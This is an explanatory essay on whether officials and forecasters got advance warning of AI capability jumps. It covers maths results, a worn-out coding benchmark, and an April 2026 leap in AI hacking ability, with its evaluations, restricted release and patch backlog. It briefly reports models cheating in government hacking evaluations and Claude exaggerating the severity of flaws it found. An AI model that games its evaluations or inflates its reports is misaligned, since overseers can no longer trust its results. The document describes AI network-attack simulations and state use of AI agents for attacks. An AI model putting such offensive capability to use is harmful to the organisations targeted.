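The people in these experiments were online volunteers, students, parents and consultants. None of the studies tested the officials who decide whether a country or an agency prepares for a new AI ability. The consultants come closest because they were professionals writing advice for someone else to act on, but they were using AI to solve a business problem, not judging what other people might do with it.

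Officials could do better than the participants because they can consult specialists, pay for tests and take weeks over a decision. A good testing programme would also give them the kind of feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants. But officials could also do worse, because many will see AI mainly through their own office software and the reports they receive, and the consultants' graders found wrong answers more convincing when AI had helped to write them. Researchers could settle some of this fairly cheaply by showing staff at a cybersecurity agency an AI system's clumsy attempt at a routine office task, then asking them to estimate how well it can hack. So far, the psychological evidence makes it plausible that officials have blind spots but doesn't show that they do. Professional forecasters are easier to judge because they write their predictions down.

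## Did benchmarks and forecasts give advance notice?

Benchmark scores also have dates, so we can check what someone following them at the time could have known. Mathematics is the fairest field for this check because researchers have tested AI on it at every level from school exercises to unsolved problems, the answers are fairly easy to mark, and it is now one of AI's strongest areas.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

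In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The best model they tried got 6.9% of them right.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 6.9% on MATH |
| June 2022 | Google's model Minerva gets 50.3% on MATH |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind reaches silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 28 points out of 42 |
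| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard, with 35 points out of 42 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points |
| By mid-September 2026 | An OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million Millennium Prize |
| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI publishes 372 results on open problems |
| November 20, 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude |

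An official who saw MATH scores rise from 7% to 50% in fifteen months could have concluded that school mathematics would soon stop being hard for AI. But the same models had weaknesses that were much easier to talk about. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people mocked frontier models a few years ago for being unable to multiply numbers consistently.

The olympiad results were a stronger sign. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's systems, and the systems then spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, the systems read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. Contests were clearly about to stop being informative, but it was much less clear what this meant for research, because contest setters know that every problem has a reasonably short solution, while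 nobody knows whether an open problem has one.

Even when AI began to solve open problems, the evidence was ambiguous. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that people usually reacted by suggesting that nobody had seriously attempted these problems, or that something close to the solution was already in print. At an OpenAI event in March 2026, speakers were still discussing AI as an occasionally helpful collaborator. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by a single mathematician, Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what made those problems unusual. A cautious official could reasonably have decided that AI was succeeding only in an area of mathematics unusually suited to it.

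That reading held for about six weeks. By mid-September AI had solved Navier–Stokes, which Patel says took 88 hours. On September 22, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in two years, "or even three months" (Auffinger, 2026). OpenAI released its 372 results two weeks later.

The intervals in the table shrink. The Erdős conjecture result came ten months after olympiad gold, the Navier–Stokes result came about four months after that, and the last two events are 45 days apart. An institution that needed ten months to respond to AI capable of solving famous open problems would have had to start by late 2025, when the best evidence it had was the olympiad result, on six problems written for teenagers.

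### How large the break was

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which prevents obscure problems from inflating the count. AI and people together resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The old record for a single year was four, so the recent pace was sixteen times the record. The analysis also found that 95 of the top 300 fell during 2026. People working without AI resolved only seven of those, according to the passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

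OpenAI's October release shows how an ordinary benchmark score might have missed the model's ability in research mathematics. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and obtained 372 results, a rate of 9%. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. A benchmark score of 9% would have made the model look weak, but Leech and colleagues think these results may have made up the biggest single day in the history of mathematics.

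A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so the model did not need an elaborate set-up that outsiders could have watched OpenAI build. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had not released the model, so tests of public models could not have measured the ability before the company announced it.

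### How a coding test wore out

Mathematicians can always find a harder problem. In programming, the standard test itself became unreliable while companies and officials were still using it.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, each of its 500 tasks is based on a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. At launch, GPT-4o could solve about a third of the tasks. A year later the best score was 74.9%. Over the next six months it rose more slowly, to 80.9%.

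Faulty tests may partly explain why that curve rose rapidly and then flattened. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's explanation, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (OpenAI, 2026), reports that OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. An official looking at the curve in early 2026 might well have inferred that progress in AI coding was slowing.

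Those percentages come to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that always wrote correct code but could not guess what the faulty tests required would have scored about 84%. The leading score was already within about three points of that, so the faulty tests accounted for most of the plateau.

The benchmark had another fault, which raised scores. The tasks and their solutions were public, so developers' training data could include them. Since the first fault lowered scores, a model that scored 81% could have been either better or worse than that in reality. In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a measure of the frontier and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July it had audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026)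 estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

So the first test was useful for at most eighteen months, and its recommended successor lasted less than five months before the same company found serious faults in it. Older tests lasted far longer. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at an MIT research centre, gives the example of a 1998 benchmark on which AI did not reach human level until 2015. An agency that takes two years to write a rule can no longer assume that the test named in the rule will still work when the rule takes effect.

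In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes publishing no leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. The second score would have shown whether models were still improving on the tasks that worked. But it would not have made the benchmark harder, so models would still have reached the top.

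### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in AI abilities well before 2026. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of smaller models. If important abilities behave like this, benchmarks give no advance notice, because scores stay flat until the ability has appeared.

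Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. They examined abilities that researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only when the model's answer matched the correct one exactly, and the other only when the model rated the correct option highest. When they instead measured how far the models' arithmetic answers were from the correct ones, the improvement was gradual. They also produced an apparent jump in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

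The arithmetic is the same as for the five-step plan with one weak step, but here there are ten steps and all of them improve together.

| Year | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |

The success rate per step (middle column) rises by about ten points a year throughout. The success rate on the whole task (right-hand column) rises by less than three points in the first two years and by 55 in the last year. Somebody who saw only the whole-task rate would probably dismiss the system in year 2. With the per-step rate, the same person could work out that the system would pass 50% on the whole task once it got each step right 93% of the time, and so could expect this early in year 5, more than two years ahead.

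Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants advance warning, provided somebody records performance on the individual steps. The jump in the right-hand column is still real, because a single gap invalidates a proof even if the other nine steps are sound, and much of the harm and usefulness of AI also depends on completing the whole task. Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps also occurred on tasks that don't involve a series of steps.

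For the Riemann hypothesis, a partial result came first. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement of the same kind. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes one mathematician, Tim Santens, as having thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Alpöge's timeline begins with another OpenAI announcement from the same day as that release and ends on November 16, when he and Claude had a proof of a generalized version of the hypothesis. Partial credit would have given a warning, but only about six weeks before the full result.

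### What the forecasters wrote down

Many forecasters were too slow about mathematics, including some with excellent records in other fields.

In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI performance on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the model Minerva reached 50% just as the first deadline passed, close to the score forecast for June 2025.

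The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting many kinds of events, and others were experts in the relevant subjects. The institute published its scoring of the short-term questions in September 2025. For each AI question, it checked what probability participants had given to the actual outcome.

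| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions but still gave the actual outcomes an average chance of only about 25%. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because AI as a whole progressed faster than people expected, and that caused all four. But they do suggest that the problem wasn't specific to mathematics, since progress in reading and general knowledge also surprised the participants.

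The institute's later expert panel, which began publishing forecasts in November 2025, still expected the most famous problems to take years. Its median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI did it within a year. This should make people less confident in the panel's other forecasts of distant milestones, although one early success doesn't refute a 20% forecast.

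The last forecasting miss, on the announced proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, was also the worst. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the record of the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast date for a proof was in the 2040s in July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so the date they believed was probably somewhat earlier, though still far from 2026. Claude did no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it estimated 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

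Here are the main forecasts with dates, including two that were too fast.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | by 1968 | 1997 |
| About half of MATH solved (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 2021 | mid-2025 | mid-2022 |
| Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold (experts) | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
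| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | mid-2025 | best score still 80.9% in February 2026 |
| AI completes day-long tasks half the time (CBMM talk) | about 2025 | early 2027 | probably by May 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Metaculus) | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |

The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. No computer did, which shows that bold forecasts about AI can be wrong.

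The other forecast of rapid progress, *AI 2027*, is harder to judge. It predicted that coding agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score that summer was about ten points lower. But if OpenAI's audit is right, 85% is slightly more than a model could score just by writing correct code. So although the forecast overestimated the score, the benchmark stopped being a good way to tell whether it also overestimated progress in programming.

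The CBMM talk extended METR's trend in time horizons, which were doubling about every seven months. This forecast was for faster progress than most experts expected at the time, but it was still too slow, since models were probably nearing METR's 16-hour measurement limit by May 2026.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a large surprise. Mowshowitz describes a betting market on whether anyone will settle P versus NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly. In one week after the Riemann proof, the price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. An agency that based its budget on such prices would have had to redo it within days.

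### Treating mathematics as a sign of what comes next

Patel changed his forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics, and his reasons are a good test of how far strength in one area can warn of advances in others. In July 2025, days before the olympiad results, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to Limitless Podcast's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). On November 13, 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

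Patel argues that current models are good at mathematics because they work persistently on well-defined problems, connect ideas from distant fields and can check whether they have succeeded. He thinks these strengths are even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians mostly value a solved conjecture for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. Patel concludes that AI that is good at combining known ideas could speed up AI research without being able to invent new fields of thought, and that the faster research would then fix AI's remaining weaknesses.

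The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He concedes that AI's progress has leaned towards easily checked work, such as finding counterexamples, but he probably overstates this tendency. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

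The comparison with AI research is weaker when it comes to how hard results are to check. A computer can check a formal proof easily and with certainty. To check a new training method, a company has to run it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has similar doubts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that he and forecasters who expect faster progress mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep improving itself for a long time using a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His view seems to have changed, since an earlier interview with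 him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

The gap between 20% and 50% matters less to an official than to the debaters, because even a one-in-five chance of something that disruptive within about two years would justify preparing now. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan in either case. But AI's progress in mathematics supports some parts of Patel's forecast better than others. It is good evidence about other work with clear goals and results that are easy to check, but much poorer evidence about "every field" by 2030, which depends on further AI research removing weaknesses that mathematics didn't test. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel wrote that he still thinks AI's limited ability to learn on the job makes it less productive at work (Patel, 2026).

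### Three different failures

"Nobody saw it coming" can describe at least three failures, and they have different remedies.

Sometimes no suitable test existed. For years, mathematics benchmarks used problems with known answers, so they couldn't show whether a model could find new ones. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems was still new when Epoch AI interviewed the mathematician Daniel Litt about it and asked whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. Outsiders also had no access to the model behind the October results before OpenAI announced them. The remedy is to build tests before they seem necessary and to give evaluators access to unreleased models. Uneven progress makes missing tests more likely because more tests are needed to cover every field.

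Sometimes the trend was visible and people discounted it. Minerva's score of 50% on the MATH benchmark became public in the summer of 2022, while the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was still running, yet participants gave low odds to the progress that followed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Now that it has, he writes, some of them want to wait for the next thing AI can't do. More tests wouldn't help these people, but it might help to write down in advance which result will trigger which action, so that nobody can choose a new threshold after AI has crossed the old one.

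The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good warning sign because people had named it as one decades before, so nobody could have selected it afterwards. Yudkowsky argues, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes came on famous problems that happened to suit it.

Sometimes the trend itself changes. Someone extending the 1992 to 2025 record of solved problems would reasonably have predicted a handful for 2026. The ten-step effect may explain part of the break, since a count of only complete proofs can hide steady gains. But a better measure wouldn't have removed all of the surprise, because AI also improved faster than the seven-month trend in task length, which was fairly smooth. Even the companies that build the models underestimate them. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with a researcher at OpenAI, Brown says that "we never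 want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI."

Officials can't prevent a trend from breaking, but they can plan for a range of speeds instead of only the most likely one. If a forecast says an ability is three years away, and similar forecasts have recently been too slow by a factor of three or four, the ability could plausibly arrive within a year. A defence that takes eighteen months to build would then be late even if work started now. Trends would also have broken this way if AI had improved evenly, so these surprises count against forecasting more than against uneven progress. Cases where people discounted a trend count against neither, because uneven progress did produce an early sign and the people who saw it decided it could wait.

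## What did the 2026 jump in AI hacking ability show?

Hacking is a more serious test than mathematics of whether institutions get useful warning of AI progress. An early proof of the Riemann hypothesis did no harm to people who had expected one in the 2040s, but a bank or hospital that prepares too late for AI hacking may lose money or have to close. A missing benchmark can't explain any lack of warning, because a government had been measuring AI's hacking ability for more than two years when it jumped in April 2026.

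### The signs before April

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI systems' hacking ability since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of the trends. In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a person, that models can complete half the time. For the best models, this rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to more than an hour by the middle of 2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so it already allowed for faster growth.

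In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold under the old estimate. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May, describes the February estimate as internal, so outsiders still had the slower figure.

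The other early signs came from Anthropic. Late in 2025 it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to attack about 30 targets, with the AI doing most of the work. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning senior officials that its unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had already obtained a draft announcement that called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

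On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

| Sign | Date | Time before the announcement | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes expert-level tasks | 2025 | up to a year | AISI, then the public from December |
| Doubling time of eight months | December 2025 | nearly four months | anyone |
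| Doubling time of 4.7 months | February 2026 | five to nine weeks | AISI |
| Anthropic's warnings and the leaked draft | March 2026 | one to five weeks | senior officials, then news readers |

An institution's warning time therefore depended on whom it knew and what it read. A bank that followed AISI's publications had nearly four months' notice that AI was getting better at hacking, though it would have underestimated how quickly. A bank that relied on general news had a few weeks at most.

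### What AISI's tests found

AISI uses two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a regulator who tested only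 at each launch would have missed the doubling in the success rate on The Last Ones.

AISI also recorded how far each attempt got, and by that measure the jump looks smaller. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But if we count only complete attacks, Mythos Preview had three successes and Opus 4.6 had none. Counting only complete proofs can hide progress in mathematics in the same way, though here AISI did measure the steps. By late March, it had described how seven models performed on its two simulations, so specialists could have seen that frontier models were getting about halfway through a full attack.

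The simpler tests are becoming too easy to measure the newest models. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both clearly beat the 4.7-month trend, but with tests this easy, AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

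The simulations were also easier than many real targets. The model started with access to the network, which had no defenders and little defensive software, and it wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but didn't know how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI planned new simulations with active defenders, but its list of posts up to late October includes no results from them. It also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill it wanted to test.

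### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's overall index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Someone planning around the trend would have expected hacking ability like Mythos Preview's in about November 2026, with the interval giving a range of July 2026 to May 2027.

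Epoch's index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An attacker also needs to find the flaw, which is a different skill. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws, because every benchmark it knew of for that skill was saturated.

The rise in reported software flaws may reflect harder searching as well as more capable models. Twenty-one major organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so organizations were also searching much harder. Epoch thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent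 as much on running them.

Results from curl, a widely used code library, support this. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. Curl is a demanding test, since its code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

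If Epoch is right, defenders could have begun much of Project Glasswing's work before April with models anyone could buy. The more alarming skill, building attacks, drew attention to a useful skill that models had already had for some time.

James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at the think tank CEPA, is sceptical for a different reason. Lewis thinks that countries such as Russia, China and the United States have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost, and that their attacks already succeed so often that cheaper ones would add little damage. Lewis sees the main beneficiaries as criminals and smaller countries that could not afford skilled hackers, and expects a damaging and expensive surge in crime that doesn't threaten society's survival. This argument is a reason to panic less, but preparation would still matter because a hospital that only a few governments could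 previously have attacked would have many more possible attackers.

### Why a tracked trend still caused alarm

On the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks three days later, and the Bank of England was planning to meet banks and insurers.

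The following week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Mythos dominated the discussions, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Until about a week earlier, most of the officials had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said, "It reminds us how fast the AI world moves."

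Bailey was surprised even though AISI is part of the British government and had published its trend four months earlier. Part of the reason is that the trend then sped up, so even an official who had read the December report would have expected slower progress.

A doubling time is also hard for a bank supervisor to use, because it doesn't show which systems are at risk or when. AISI stresses that its trends can't be used to predict when AI will reach a particular level of ability. Anthropic's announcement was much easier to understand. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so every bank could see that it was exposed.

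Many officials also had no way to check the claim. Most European regulators had been unable to test the model, and some complained that they had not been kept informed. François-Louis Michaud, head of the European Banking Authority, said Europe was "not starting from scratch", since regulators had worked on cyber threats to banks for years and the authority had been hiring specialists. Their earlier work included the risks from quantum computing, so they had evidently paid attention to future threats, but they had not expected this one so soon.

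None of these officials said that AI's failures at easy tasks had reassured them. Before April, the IMF meetings' likely agenda was full of other urgent problems. The officials failed to notice an area where AI was strong, but there is no sign that its weaknesses elsewhere were the reason.

The response was improvised. Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, notes that the April 7 meeting with the banks produced no rules, written record or public statement. Shah proposes that regulators decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, then send participants a written summary for their boards to act on. He would also include large energy and healthcare organizations. That seems sensible, since the five banks whose chief executives attended were among the institutions best able to protect themselves.

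### How much time did the restricted release buy?

The restricted release was an attempt to use the time before such hacking ability became widely available. That time was short if it ended when another company sold a similar model. Twenty-three days after the announcement, on April 30, Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

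GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. AISI thought both models had improved as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, other developers will reach the same level without trying to build a hacking tool. Epoch AI thinks the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was still much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks.

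Anthropic and OpenAI can still block some misuse of their own models, so the gap between closed and open-weight models is a better measure of the time gained. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the simpler tasks, but only one from November 2025 on the simulated attacks. AISI is more confident in the four-month figure because it has few simulations and can't tell whether a model gets stuck in them because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

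Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the test. Epoch AI finds an average gap of 4 months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. When developers can see the questions, open-weight models may therefore look closer to the frontier than they are.

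If open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Epoch's trend would have predicted the first frontier model at that level in about November. The jump may therefore have been so large that a government planning around the trend would have expected the first such model just as anyone became able to download one.

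AISI warns against using the gap to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump, and the first test suggests they needed more than four months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. British and American government testers found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. Kimi K3 also failed to produce the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 real software flaws, while the best models did so on about 20. Moonshot later made the weights public, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

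By autumn, open-weight models posed a danger that depended less on whether they matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an October 29 report in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. An attacker can learn roughly where a flaw is from the published fix, so they don't need an AI model that can find it.

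In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance called on organizations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees that restriction can't last and wants governments to plan for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. Restricting the model gave defenders some months to fix flaws, so the value of the restriction depends on how many they fixed.

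### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, for security flaws. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, which run inside commercial products and public services. Anthropic or a security firm checks many of the findings before reporting them, but others go to the maintainers without that check.

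The first widely reported repair figures were very low. Coopersmith (2026) copied them from Anthropic's website to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
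| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers were known to have fixed. At the rate of known fixes, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

Timing partly explains the May figure. Software developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many more patches soon. But by November 2, more than five months had passed since the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that first group, about 60% of those flaws still had no known patch.

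These counts have several problems. Anthropic says it may miss patches that developers release without an announcement. Reports that did not go through the outside check may include false alarms, and the November figures cover flaws found by several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, after almost five months, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202.

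Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude was more reliable at finding real flaws than at judging whether they mattered to the software's users. That left the judgement to maintainers, who were already short of time. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

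Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have fixed by November. The comparison is rough, because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix. But it suggests that the main shortage was of people with the time and authority to approve repairs, rather than of AI that could help write them.

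A patch also protects only those who install it. Anthropic's figures count fixes that developers have released, which users may not have installed yet. As the Firefox result shows, releasing a fix can help attackers in the meantime. Defenders therefore have to speed up every step from discovery to installation, because speeding up only discovery leaves more known flaws open at once.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

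In October 2026, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026) reports that organizations rushed to update their systems and some websites temporarily shut down.

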